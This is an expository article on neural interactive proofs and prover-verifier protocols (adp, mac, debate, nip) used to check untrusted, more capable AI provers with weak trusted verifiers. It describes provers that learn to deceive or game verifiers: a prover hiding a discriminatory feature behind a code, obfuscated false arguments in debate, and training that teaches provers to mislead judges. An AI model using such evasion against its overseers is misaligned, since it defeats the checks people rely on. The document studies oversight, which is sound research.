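# Neural interactive proofs and learned multi-prover protocols

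## Interactive proofs and what it means to learn one

In a neural interactive proof, one neural network, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The verifier may question the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. The verifier is simple enough for people to trust but too weak to decide on its own whether the claim is true. The prover is more capable, but nobody has good grounds to trust it. Some versions have several provers. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, with algorithms in both roles. Machine-learning researchers later adopted the idea to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard or too long to check directly.

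*Verification in ML*, a set of lecture notes by Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand (2026), describes a client who gives data to a company and gets back a trained model. The client wants to know whether the model is any good, but retraining it would defeat the purpose of hiring the company, so checking the model must take much less work than training it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), gives an example where a good average score is not enough. A student asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that does not show whether this answer is right. An explanation from the model helps only if the student can tell a correct explanation from a merely convincing one.

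*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives a programming example that is closer to current practice. A powerful system writes code in ways people find hard to follow, and a weaker, trusted system that could not write the code itself has to decide whether each program matches its plain-English description.

### The classical definition

A decision problem consists of a set X of possible inputs and a subset S of inputs for which the correct answer is yes. In the programming case, an input is a description paired with a program, and S contains the pairs in which the program matches the description. The claim being verified is always that the given input belongs to S. The prover and verifier both see the input and exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. Either party may make random choices, so the verifier accepts a given input with some probability.

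Two numbers describe how well this works:

- The completeness error, ε_c, is the highest probability, over true claims, that the verifier rejects when the prover follows the protocol.
- The soundness error, ε_s, is the highest probability, over false claims and all provers, that the verifier accepts.

A prover and verifier form a valid proof system when ε_c + ε_s < 1. The threshold is 1 because a verifier that ignores the conversation and accepts everything with probability p rejects true claims with probability 1 − p and accepts false ones with probability p, so its errors total 1. A total below 1 means that the conversation helps even in the worst case, and repeating the protocol can then reduce both errors. Suppose ε_c is 0.3 and ε_s is 0.6. Over a thousand independent runs, a true claim should be accepted at least about 70% of the time and a false one at most about 60%. A verifier that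 accepts a claim only if it passes at least 65% of the runs brings both errors below one percent. Textbooks often fix both errors at one third, a choice that Goldbring (2021), in *The Connes Embedding Problem*, calls somewhat arbitrary for this reason.

Completeness concerns a single cooperative prover, but soundness must hold for every possible prover because the verifier cannot tell whether the one it faces is honest. In the classical setting, soundness holds even against a prover that has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's full specification.

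Work with language models sometimes uses a weaker soundness requirement. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires only that no adversarial prover from the same model family can fool the verifier. This is reasonable when the user knows which model's answers the verifier will check, but it does not protect against stronger future models.

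### Proving that two graphs differ

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renaming, which the verifier checks edge by edge. Showing that they are *not* isomorphic is harder. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the obvious written proof would have to rule out all n! possible renamings of n vertices. For ten vertices, that is 3,628,800 renamings.

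Take a hexagon as graph 1 and a pair of separate triangles as graph 2. Both have six vertices and six edges, and every vertex has two neighbours, so a verifier that can only count neighbours sees no difference. The conversation, which Goldbring sets out for graphs in general, gets round this:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick graph 1 or graph 2, then shuffles the vertex labels of the chosen graph at random. Call the result H.
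2. The verifier sends H to the prover and asks which graph it came from.
3. The prover answers 1 or 2.
4. The verifier accepts if the answer matches the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a capable prover can always work out which of them H matches, so the completeness error is 0. If they are isomorphic, the claim is false, and a random shuffle of graph 1 has exactly the same distribution as a random shuffle of graph 2. H then reveals nothing about the coin, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess, and it is right half the time. One round therefore gives ε_c = 0 and ε_s = 1/2, which is already valid. If the verifier runs 20 rounds with fresh coins and accepts only if every answer is right, a cheating prover passes with probability (1/2)^20, or one in 1,048,576, while an honest prover still always passes.

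Interaction matters here because the prover must answer a question it did not choose, but without randomness it adds almost nothing. If the verifier picked graphs by a fixed rule, such as alternating from graph 1, a cheating prover could recite 1, 2, 1, 2 and pass. More generally, the prover could work out the whole exchange beforehand and submit it as an ordinary written proof. Randomness alone probably adds little too, since most complexity theorists expect that whatever a computer can do quickly with coin tosses it can also do quickly without them. Together, interaction and randomness let the verifier check answers to a much wider range of problems, including every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

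The verifier in an interactive proof accepts a small chance of being fooled. A valid proof system with a deterministic verifier has zero soundness error, but Hammond and Adam-Day note that requiring zero error limits the problems it can verify to those with short written proofs. Likewise, if a neural network acts as the verifier and its questions are predictable, a prover can prepare for them.

Some interactive proofs work only if the verifier hides its coin tosses from the prover. In the graph conversation, for example, a prover that saw the coin could read off the answer. But every problem that has an interactive proof with hidden coins also has one, with a different conversation, in which the prover sees every toss.

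### A verifier that has to learn what to ask

People who understood graphs designed the coin flip and the shuffle. Nobody has a comparable procedure for deciding whether a program matches an English description, and Hammond and Adam-Day assume that turning such descriptions into formal specifications is impractical or impossible. Their verifier is instead a network trained on inputs drawn from some distribution, each labelled with the correct verdict. Training adjusts the network to make a wrong final verdict less likely. The researcher still fixes the protocol, which covers how many agents there are, who speaks when, who sees which messages and what each agent is rewarded for. The network must learn what to ask and how to interpret the replies.

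For the graph problem, such a verifier would start with pairs marked "isomorphic" or "not isomorphic" and a way to exchange messages with the prover. The labels give no hint that it should toss coins or shuffle graphs. Through training, it would have to find a question whose answer separates the two cases, while the prover was changing in response to it. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that this kind of training also partly teaches a powerful prover to mislead a weaker judge, and that the skill might carry over to misleading people.

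The more serious loss from learning a protocol is the guarantee. In the graph conversation, a short argument covers every false claim and every prover, whereas training covers only a finite sample of claims and whatever prover the verifier faced at the time. A verifier that gives the right verdict on 99% of test inputs can still have a soundness error of 1, because one false claim is enough if some message reliably persuades the verifier to accept it. This is why Hammond and Adam-Day separate the average loss, which ordinary training reduces, from the worst-case loss, which is the error probability on the input where the verifier does worst. They also warn that the methods in their current form do not guarantee safety, and that the theory loses much of its strength when it moves from cryptography to machine learning.

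Other researchers avoid the problem by keeping the verifier fixed. In the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues, for example, only the prover learns, and the verifier is an algorithm that a person has proved to have a small soundness error. *iSMC* (2026) describes another example, a model checker (a program that tests whether a system's design meets its requirements) built around a hand-designed interactive proof.

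A person can also carry out the fixed procedure. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule written by a language model has conflicts. If the organiser checks one of the schedule's J requirements, chosen uniformly at random, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least 1/J however the model argues. This bound follows from the structure of the task and needs no labelled data, but Zhang and colleagues leave it to each application to supply a task with such a structure. They also allow for human mistakes in checking, which the classical definition does not.

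A fixed verifier offers more than a learned one can when someone can write down a sound check, so the case for learning rests on the many tasks where nobody can write one. Hammond and Adam-Day go further and hypothesize that interactive proofs will scale best to real machine-learning systems if the verifier learns the protocol.

### Why the verifier should commit first

Training two networks with different rewards is a game, and its outcome depends on the rules. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed rules meant to make a reliable proof system the outcome of rational play. The verifier earns a reward for the correct answer, and the prover earns one when the verifier says yes, whether or not the claim is true. Their rewards therefore conflict only when the claim is false.

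Game theory has two main notions of a stable outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, taking into account that the other will then respond as well as it can.

The binary erasure channel, a toy problem from Anil and colleagues, shows the difference. In a simplified version, the prover sees a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier must guess the bit without seeing it. The prover always wants the verifier to answer "1". It can send "1", "0" or a blank, but it cannot send "1" when the bit is 0 or "0" when the bit is 1. The message "1" therefore proves that the bit is 1, while a blank proves nothing because the prover can send it for either bit.

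In the desired Nash equilibrium, the prover sends "1" whenever it can, and the verifier outputs 1 only when it receives that message. In another equilibrium, the prover always sends a blank and the verifier always guesses at even odds. Neither gains by changing its strategy alone, because the verifier learns nothing from identical messages and would ignore any proof the prover sent. Anil and colleagues call this a coordination problem.

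If the verifier commits first, it can announce that it will output 1 only when it receives "1". The prover's best reply is to send that message whenever the bit allows. The verifier then does better than guessing at even odds, so such guessing is not a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium.

Letting the prover commit first makes things worse. In this game the prover's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to 1, so a confident "0" from the verifier gives the prover a large loss. Suppose the verifier's probability always stays between 1% and 99%. If the prover sends "1" for a 1 and a blank for a 0, the verifier learns to read blanks as 0, and the prover's average loss is about 2.3. If the prover always sends a blank, the verifier stays at 50% and the loss is only about 0.69. The prover therefore does better by sending no useful information, an outcome that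 Anil and colleagues named "flood-the-zone".

The proof of the general version covers problems where some deterministic verifier makes no errors. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the input, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. If it already knew the input, it could commit to always answering "yes" or always answering "no", whichever was correct, and no protocol would form.

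This order also matches how people use verifiers. A verifier stays fixed once deployed, and later provers adapt to it. Choosing the verifier against the prover's best reply accounts for this adaptation, which is close to what soundness requires. Hammond and Adam-Day make the definition even stricter by counting the reply that is worst for the verifier when several are equally good for the prover.

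Stackelberg equilibria take a lot of computation to find with large networks, so Anil and colleagues trained towards a Nash equilibrium instead. They then tested whether the verifier would still work as the leader, the player that commits to its strategy first, by freezing it and continuing to optimise the prover against it. In a version of the bit game with 16 possible messages, the frozen verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected every false one. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, which had no incentive to mislead it, also accepted every true claim but rejected none of the false ones. The paper labels this last figure precision in the table and specificity in the caption, but only specificity can be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.

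### One framework for many protocols

The games of Anil and colleagues allow one prover and one message. Other groups had proposed two competing provers, but their rewards and their rules about who speaks differed, which made the designs hard to compare. In a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, Hammond and Adam-Day put the designs into a common form. They describe a protocol as a set of agents, a set of channels and a rule for who may speak on each channel at each step. An agent sees only the messages on its own channels, and play ends when the verifier sends its decision.

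Four conditions make this a prover–verifier game in their sense. The deciding verifier aims to give the true answer. The verifiers cannot solve the problem by themselves, while any of the provers could. The interests of provers and verifiers must also conflict somewhere, since otherwise the verifier could take the prover's word.

Each protocol is a particular choice of agents, channels and rewards. This description covers the earlier designs, including debate between two provers, and the ones that Hammond and Adam-Day add. In the new protocols, a verifier questions one prover over several rounds, cross-examines two provers that cannot confer, or interacts with a prover that has an incentive to reveal nothing beyond the answer (a property known as zero knowledge). Hammond and Adam-Day also released code that runs the protocols on the same tasks.

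## Three earlier protocols with one message, a hostile prover or a debate

Between 2018 and 2022, three groups proposed the protocols that Hammond and Adam-Day later wrote in a common form as debate, adp and mac. In each, a weak verifier gets help from a prover it cannot trust, but the protocols guard against lying in different ways. In adp, the verifier can rely only on its own ability to check the prover's message. In mac, the verifier trains with both a helpful prover and a hostile one. In debate, a second prover can answer the first.

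In the formulas below, v(y | x, m) is the probability that the verifier gives answer y after seeing input x and message m, and E is an average over inputs.

### adp: one prover and one message

The name adp comes from "abstract decision problem", the setting in which Anil and colleagues proved their theorems. Play has two steps:

1. The prover sees the input x and sends one message m. It always sends the same message for the same input.
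2. The verifier sees x and m and divides its probability between "yes" (1) and "no" (0).

If y is the correct answer, the losses are:

- Prover: −E[log v(1 | x, m)]
- Verifier: −E[log v(y | x, m)]

As in the bit game described earlier, each loss grows as the verifier assigns less probability to the target answer, and the prover's target is always 1.

Anil and colleagues also tested a visual search task called FindThePlus. Each image is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue squares with one 3 × 3 plus hidden in it, and the answer depends on the colour of the plus. The verifier can process only part of the image, so it needs the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of the plus if it has the right colour. Otherwise, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier looks there and rejects.

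A verifier can score well in training by spotting a "tell", an accidental habit in the prover's messages that correlates with the answer, so high accuracy would not have shown that this protocol was reliable. Anil and colleagues therefore repeated the frozen-verifier test from the bit game, and also used an optimiser to adjust the messages directly until the verifier accepted them, where it could. The verifier still accepted every true claim. It rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by optimised messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover again rejected no false claims.

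A location is unusually convenient evidence because the verifier can check it with one look. The verifier in adp cannot ask questions, so it cannot carry out the graph conversation with the hidden coin. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues still kept the single message when they trained language models in 2024.

### mac: a helpful prover and a hostile one

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) wanted a classifier whose explanations people could rely on. In earlier designs, one network selected part of the input and another classified the input from that part alone. The two networks could cheat. Suppose pictures of boats and islands all contain both sea and sky. The selector can send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, so the classifier gets every picture right from patches that reveal nothing about boats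 or islands.

Their remedy is a second selector that tries to cause mistakes. The verifier is called Arthur, the helpful prover Merlin and the hostile one Morgana:

1. Merlin or Morgana, with equal probability, sees the whole input and sends Arthur one feature of it, such as a small set of pixels.
2. Arthur names a class or answers "don't know", without being told who sent the feature.

Morgana can now send the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will call it an island. To avoid this mistake, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to sea and sky, so Merlin has to find features that occur in only one class.

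With 0 standing for "don't know", the losses are:

- Merlin: −E[log v(y | x, m)]
- Morgana: E[log(v(y | x, m) + v(0 | x, m))]
- Arthur: (1 − γ) × Merlin's loss − γ × Morgana's loss

Morgana gains only when Arthur commits to a wrong class. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight Arthur's objective gives to resisting Morgana relative to understanding Merlin. Wäldchen and colleagues kept it above one half. The formulas include x because Hammond and Adam-Day's framework shows every agent the input. In the original design, Arthur classifies from the feature alone.

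Wäldchen and colleagues proved a bound on how informative Merlin's features are. A feature's precision is the probability that a random input containing it belongs to the same class as the input it came from. For two classes, Merlin's average precision is at least

1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s / (α B)).

ε_c is the rate at which Arthur fails on Merlin's features, and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana makes Arthur output a wrong class. Both are averages within the worse class, so they are weaker than the completeness and soundness errors defined earlier. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, and α compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses.

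The remaining quantity, κ, measures a property of the data that can hide cheating. For example, a dataset might have six images with one fish each in one class, and a seventh image in the other class that contains all six fish. Each fish appears once in each class, so finding it in an image gives no information about the class. Yet Merlin can use fish to signal the first class, and Morgana can exploit this only on the seventh image. Here κ is 6. With equally strong provers, balanced classes and both error rates at 5%, the bound guarantees an average precision of 90% if κ is 1, but only 71% if κ is 6. Nobody knows how to compute κ for realistic data, and Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large κ.

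They checked the bound on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST (2 against 4, and 6 against 9), where they could estimate precision by counting the images that share a feature. The measured precision never fell below the bound. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could send many pixels, but far below it when Merlin could send only a few.

A second experiment tested whether mac could hide discrimination. Using census records, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one feature, and penalised Merlin for sending "sex". With γ at 0, so that Morgana had no influence, Merlin learned a code in which it sent education for men and working hours for women. With γ at 0.67, the code stopped working and Merlin went back to sending "sex". A heavier penalty made Merlin hide the feature again, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination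 stopped. This version left out marital status and relationship because they correlate strongly with sex and Merlin could have sent them instead.

### From pixels to concepts

The mac protocol worked poorly on larger images, where the provers have too many pixels to choose from and a person learns little from a scatter of selected pixels. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in July 2025, has the provers choose from a shorter list of features. A frozen network first scores each image on a list of concepts, such as object shapes or words from image captions. Merlin and Morgana each select 12 of these concepts for synthetic scenes and 32 for photographs, and Arthur classifies the image from the selection. Only Merlin and Arthur take part after training.

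The table compares the percentage of test images that Arthur classified correctly from Merlin's selection with the accuracy of an ordinary image network given the whole image.

| Data set | mac on pixels | Neural Concept Verifier | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 (synthetic scenes) | 96.6 | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (synthetic scenes) | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 15.3 | 83.3 | 81.5 |
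| ImageNet-1k (photographs) | 35.1 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| COCOLogic (photographs with logical rules) | 42.6 | 75.4 | 65.8 |

Much of the gain on photographs probably comes from the concepts. A linear classifier on similar concepts, without provers, reached 75.4% on CIFAR-100 and 68.6% on ImageNet, where it beat the Neural Concept Verifier. The provers' contribution is clearer on COCOLogic, where the linear classifier reached only 58.8% and a nonlinear one 70.1%.

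Morgana failed to get a wrong class from Arthur on at least 97.8% of images in every data set. That figure means little without the accuracy, because "don't know" counts as a success for Arthur. The pixel version resisted Morgana on 96.3% of CIFAR-100 images but classified only 15.3% of them correctly.

Turan and colleagues also trained on scenes with a misleading shortcut, such as a colour that went with one class in training but not in the final test. When 5% of the CLEVR-Hans3 training scenes lacked the shortcut, the Neural Concept Verifier scored 98.9% on the final test, compared with 96.1% for a nonlinear classifier without provers. When every training scene had the shortcut, it scored 94.2%, slightly below the classifier's 95.0%. A hostile prover such as Morgana can expose a code between Merlin and Arthur, but she can't show that a cue is false if it fits every training example.

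The precision bound also applies to concepts, but it still depends on κ and α, which Turan and colleagues say cannot in general be estimated from data. They use the theory as motivation and do not compute the bound in their experiments.

### Debate: two provers and a judge

Debate is the oldest of the three designs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it for questions that a person could not judge unaided:

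1. Both provers see the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. The judge, who has seen all the statements, picks a winner.

In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, where the judge is the verifier, the losses are:

- First prover: −P(the verifier picks the first prover)
- Second prover: −P(the verifier picks the second prover)
- Verifier: −P(the answer of the prover it picks is correct)

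The provers' losses always add up to −1, so whatever one gains the other loses. Irving and colleagues let both provers give the same answer, so neither has to lie. They also expected the debates to be needed mainly during training, because once the provers had learned that honest answers win, a user could take an answer without running the debate.

The design rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting primes shows why this might be true. Suppose a prover claims that there are 180 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. The prover must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 180, so at least one of them is false. The opponent points to a false count, the prover splits that half in the same way, and after ten splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and test whether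 that number is prime, while a direct count would need about a thousand tests. If the prover had said 172, it could have given true counts for both halves, and the opponent would have had no false count to point to.

Irving and colleagues tried the idea on MNIST digits. They trained a judge to recognise a digit from four or six randomly chosen non-black pixels, then froze it. One prover argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The provers took turns choosing pixels to reveal and could not lie about them. A search program, rather than a trained network, chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge.

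| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its answer | Debate, liar commits to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The results in the last column, which people usually quote, are not directly comparable with the judge's accuracy alone, because the judge alone chooses among ten digits but compares only two when the liar commits to an answer. This advantage is partly offset by the requirement that the honest prover win against all nine possible lies for an image to count, though it can choose different pixels against each lie. In the middle column, the judge still chooses among ten digits, and any wrong choice counts as a win for the liar. Debate raised accuracy in that setting by 11.5 points with four pixels and by 15 with six.

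The successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule against showing black pixels, which stopped an honest prover from refuting an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

They deliberately kept the judge fixed, because training it alongside the provers would have required the correct answers, which debate is supposed to work without. The learned protocols in Hammond and Adam-Day's framework lose that advantage because their verifier trains on labelled examples and then has to generalise.

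Arthur hears from one prover at a time in mac, whereas the judge in a debate hears both sides, and Wäldchen and colleagues built an example in which this difference matters. One class contains the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on, and the other contains (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6) and so on. Apart from the ends of the list, every number appears once in each class, so seeing a single number does not reveal the class. In a debate, Merlin can always reveal the smaller number. If Merlin reveals a 3 in first place, the pair is (3, 4) or (3, 2), and Arthur chooses the one with the larger total, (3, 4). This rule is always right, and Morgana cannot spoil it because revealing the other number only confirms the pair.

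Debate therefore always gives the correct verdict here, even though no single message carries evidence about the class. In mac, both error rates are one third even when Arthur and Merlin play as well as possible. Debate is the better choice for someone who only wants the correct answer, but there is reason to prefer mac if each message should also serve as an explanation.

Later work on debate has mostly moved away from images, although *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a formal study of the game, mentions a follow-up by Kovařík that used debate to train an image classifier. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) summarises a serious problem that Barnes and Christiano found in 2020. A dishonest debater can build a false argument so long and complicated that the honest one has no short rebuttal.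 In the prime example the honest prover can always find the false half, but here the honest debater may know that something is wrong without being able to say where.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras have since proposed doubly-efficient debate (2023), in which the provers need only a feasible amount of computation, and prover–estimator debate (2025), which is meant to avoid such obscure arguments. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues this theoretical work. Arnesen and colleagues, among others, have tested debate with language models.

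### Where the guarantee for adp stops

When Hammond and Adam-Day ran adp, mac and debate on code, all three improved modestly on the solo verifier. Adp's theorem, the exact match between equilibria and sound protocols described earlier, seems the closest of the three to what a designer wants. Its proof assumes that some deterministic verifier makes no errors. If the verifier's current strategy makes errors, it can switch to the perfect one, the prover will respond with correct proofs, and the verifier's loss will drop to zero. Without a perfect strategy, the verifier has to trade errors on some inputs against errors on others.

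Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 7 states that the match then fails in both directions. A valid proof system need not be an equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system. Their example has four inputs, 0 to 3, and the correct answer is "yes" for the odd ones. The prover may use only three strategies:

| Input | Correct answer | Prover A sends | Prover B sends | Prover C sends |
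|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | no | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The paper's table swaps Prover A's messages, so the messages here follow the paper's formula, the remainder when the input is divided by 2. With probability 5/8, the verifier follows rule 1, which accepts messages 1 and 2. Otherwise it follows rule 2, which accepts messages 0 and 1. It therefore always accepts message 1, never accepts message 3, and accepts message 0 with probability 3/8 and message 2 with probability 5/8.

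With prover A, the verifier accepts both true claims every time, so the completeness error is 0. The most successful lie is sending message 2 on input 2, which works with probability 5/8, so the soundness error is 5/8. The two errors sum to less than 1, so the system is valid. But prover A sends 0 on input 2, which succeeds with probability 3/8, while prover B sends 2. If inputs 0, 1 and 2 each have probability 0.2, switching from A to B lowers the prover's loss from about 0.39 to about 0.29, so the valid system is not an equilibrium.

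This failure is fairly harmless, since the same verifier paired with prover B is still valid, with the same errors. Validity only requires the honest prover to do well on true claims, while equilibrium also requires it to lie as well as it can on false ones. The soundness error of 5/8 depends on the short list of strategies. A prover that could send 1 on a false claim would always succeed, and Anil and colleagues' original definition allows a prover that always sends 1.

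The other direction would be more serious, because a designer who trained the system to equilibrium could end up with an unreliable verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day claim that this happens in the same example once the verifier can also use rule 3, which accepts everything. Their equilibrium pairs prover C with a mixture of all three rules, but the printed strategies do not support it. Prover B sends the same messages as prover C except on input 3, where B sends a 1, which the verifier always accepts, and C sends a 3, which the verifier sometimes rejects. The prover would therefore switch to B. Reworking the example gives an equilibrium in which the verifier uses rules 1 and 2 half the time each, with errors of 0 and 1/2, which is valid.

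The claim itself is still correct, as a different example shows. Let the verifier choose among three rules that ignore the prover's message, with no rule that rejects everything:

| Input | Probability | Correct answer | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.05 | yes | accept | accept | reject |
| F | 0.05 | no | reject | reject | accept |
| C1 | 0.45 | no | accept | reject | reject |
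| C2 | 0.45 | no | reject | accept | reject |

The system is valid if the verifier uses rules 1 and 2 half the time each. It then always accepts T, never accepts F, and accepts C1 and C2 half the time, so the errors are 0 and 1/2. Its average loss is about 0.62. But because rule 3 is right on both common inputs, the verifier can lower its loss to about 0.26 by using rule 3 with probability 0.8 and the other two with probability 0.1 each. No other mix gives a lower loss, so this is the equilibrium. At this equilibrium, the verifier rejects the only true claim 80% of the time and accepts F 80% of the time. The errors add up to 1.6, so the system is far from valid.

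The loss function rewards the verifier's behavior in this example because mistakes on rare inputs add little to the average loss. Hammond and Adam-Day's nip protocol changes the loss functions to account for the worst case and lets the verifier send queries.

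## One prover answering the verifier's questions

The nip protocol has one prover, one verifier and one channel between them. A run goes as follows:

1. Both agents see the input, such as a program and the description it should match.
2. The verifier sends a question.
3. The prover replies, having seen the whole conversation so far.
4. The verifier either asks another question, which can depend on every earlier reply, or ends the run by accepting or rejecting.

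When Hammond and Adam-Day ran nip with language models, they told the verifier to ask one question per round, up to a limit, and to decide once it had asked enough. They told the prover to argue for acceptance whether or not the program was correct.

### What questions add to a single message

A prover that sends only one message also chooses what to discuss. In adp, it can describe the parts of a program that work and leave out the part that does not. If the verifier can ask questions, it can ask about the part the prover left out.

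In one run from before training, the program was supposed to count the swaps of two numbers that would let a list be split into two parts with equal sums. The verifier asked how the program found the point x where it tried to split the list, and then what it did when the sums at x were unequal. The prover replied that the program's count was then a "rough estimation". The task called for an exact count, and the verifier rejected the program. Hammond and Adam-Day do not say whether the program was wrong. The verifier could hardly have asked its last question without the earlier replies. In a printed run from after training, the verifier asked about ties, negative numbers, a running product and one-element lists. Those questions read more like a checklist, and none followed up on what the prover had just said.

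Classical interactive proofs can work even if the verifier sends only fresh coin tosses, because the prover must commit to each answer before it learns the next question. But random questions alone are often weak. The prover in the debate example claims that there are 180 primes below 1,024 when there are 172. With no opponent to point to a false count, the verifier has to pick a half at random at each of the ten splits. The prover can arrange its false counts so that the verifier has only an 8 in 1,024 chance, or 1 in 128, of ending at a number the prover has lied about. The verifier would do as well by asking about one random number. Classical protocols avoid this problem by rewriting the claim as a statement about polynomials, so that one false value forces errors almost everywhere and a random question is likely to find one. Nobody knows how to do this for the claim that a program matches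 an English description, so a learned verifier has to look for the flaw by following up on whatever seems suspicious.

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster tried this in *Trust but Verify* (2026) with language models that they did not train for the task. The prover gives an answer supported by three to five sub-claims. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the sub-claim it finds least convincing, in which case the prover may revise its answer. Their main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The verifier accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of those were right, a rate about 30 percentage points higher than for the other answers.

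Follow-up questions can explain only part of that gap. The runs took about three model calls per question, or roughly one challenge for every two questions, so the verifier often gave its verdict after reading only the first statement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, the gap disappeared or reversed for some weaker pairs of models. Sedoc and colleagues attributed this to verifiers that lacked the knowledge to judge the replies.

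Small questions can also be easier to check reliably than one long argument. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check a claimed product of two matrices. The person can multiply the matrices out, or run five quick random tests, each of which passes a wrong product at most half the time. For the same total effort, they calculate that the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% for the multiplication, because people make mistakes, and at most 3.3% for the five tests. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If the multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, its bound falls to 3.4%, almost the same as for the tests.

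### What each agent is rewarded for

Let W₁ be the verifier's highest error probability on any true claim, and W₀ its highest error probability on any false claim, given the strategies the two agents are using. The losses in nip are:

- Verifier: W₁ + W₀
- Prover: W₁ − W₀

W₁ is the completeness error, and W₀ is the soundness error if the prover lies as well as it can. Lowering W₁ reduces both agents' losses, so they cooperate on true claims. They are opponents on false claims, because the prover's loss falls as its best lie succeeds more often.

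These losses fix the failure described at the end of the previous section, where a verifier with adp's loss neglected the rare inputs T and F. Under nip, input frequencies no longer matter, and the verifier does best with the valid mix of rules 1 and 2.

### Equilibria and valid proof systems

Hammond and Adam-Day prove in Theorem 8 that, for any problem with a valid proof system, a prover and verifier form such a system exactly when they are an approximate verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium of the nip game. "Approximate" means that each agent's loss is less than a set tolerance above the lowest it could achieve. The exact match for adp, by contrast, holds only where some verifier can avoid every mistake.

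For simplicity, suppose the prover always replies as well as it can and only the verifier has a tolerance. The prover sees the input, so it can give its best proof of a true claim and its best lie for a false one. The verifier's loss is then the sum of the completeness and soundness errors. Let m be the smallest sum any verifier can reach, and let the tolerance be 1 − m.

- Suppose the pair is an approximate equilibrium. The verifier's loss is less than m + (1 − m), which is 1, so the system is valid.
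- Suppose the system is valid. The verifier's loss is below 1 and no strategy can bring it below m, so switching would gain the verifier less than 1 − m. The pair is an approximate equilibrium.

The second step works only if the prover lies well, which validity does not require. A prover that is honest about false claims must therefore be replaced by one that lies before the prover and verifier count as an equilibrium.

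Hammond and Adam-Day's own proof has the same outline, but it also gives the prover a tolerance of 1 − m, which leaves a gap. Suppose m is 0.2, reached by a verifier with errors of 0 and 0.2. The prover's tolerance is then 0.8, so the prover may withhold proofs of true claims until the completeness error approaches 0.8 and the verifier's loss approaches 1. They judge the verifier by the worst reply within the prover's tolerance, and they define the verifier's tolerance as one minus the lowest loss it can guarantee against such replies. In this example, the verifier's tolerance is therefore 0.

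A valid system can have errors of 0.4 and 0.5 and a verifier that rejects whenever it gets no proof. The prover can then withhold every proof and stay within its tolerance, which gives the verifier a loss of 1.5. The verifier could reduce this loss by switching strategies, so this valid system is not an equilibrium. The printed proof's step from valid systems to equilibria is incomplete because it covers only deviations by the prover. Setting the prover's tolerance to zero, as in the sketch above, repairs the theorem.

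### What a valid system is worth

The theorem works because the tolerance is exactly large enough to include every system whose errors add up to less than 1. A designer who reaches an approximate equilibrium therefore has a valid system, but possibly a poor one. For example, a system with errors of 0.40 and 0.50 is valid, although its verifier may reject four true claims in ten and accept a false claim half the time. A smaller tolerance would give a stronger guarantee, but the equilibrium would be harder to reach in training.

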